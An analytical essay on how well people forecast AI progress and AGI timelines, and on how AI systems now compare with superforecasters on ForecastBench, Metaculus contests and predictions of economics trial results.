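Forecasters of AI test scores seem to react slowly to recent trends. Experts and superforecasters guessed too low in 2022, in late 2025 on programming problems, and in spring 2026 on the time horizon. A forecaster who noticed this pattern could have corrected for it by giving more weight to recent trends. But a large upward correction in early 2025 would have made forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified worse, because the volunteers were already too optimistic.

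Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Metaculus's median went from April 2030 to June 2033 and back in less than two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that their dates moved later during 2025, before moving sharply earlier in 2026. These shifts look more like overreaction to each year's news than slow reaction, although the news did change. In July 2025 METR reported that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, and by autumn 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

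How much a change in a forecast matters also depends on how much uncertainty the forecaster admitted beforehand. In October 2025, Metaculus's forecasters had a 50% range from 2028 to 2045, so a three-year shift in the median was unremarkable. The AI Futures Project's change in November was more troubling, because its own model had almost ruled out the evidence that caused it. Its forecasters are learning quickly, but they were overconfident in the model in August and could be overconfident again now.

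### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become good forecasters sooner than people expected. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on topics such as economic data, conflicts and elections. According to Good Judgment, in a survey published in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

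This comparison calls for caution because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the institute therefore has to adjust statistically for how hard the newer questions are. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

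Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see the current price or community forecast for each of these. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August would have scored better by simply copying that price or forecast. None, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. An AI can therefore look as good as a superforecaster on these questions by staying close to the crowd's forecast.

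In a live contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time, so the bots aren't compared with old human forecasts. The bots' score relative to the professionals was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero would be a draw. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, now thinks it is close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the change of mind.

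AI can also predict the results of some research. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on economics studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models were given the studies' plans. On the most recent studies, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for simply guessing the average effect in other papers. The models were also fairly well calibrated. About 80% of results fell inside the ranges that the models said had an 80% chance of containing them, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

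Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within months. Nobody knows whether AI can forecast the distribution of power in 2050 better than people can. Asking today's models to "predict" 2025 as if it were 2000 wouldn't help, because their training data covers what happened. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2000 and score its forecasts for the following 25 years. That would be a much larger test of long-range forecasting than Tetlock's questions, which 47 people answered in 1988 and 1997.
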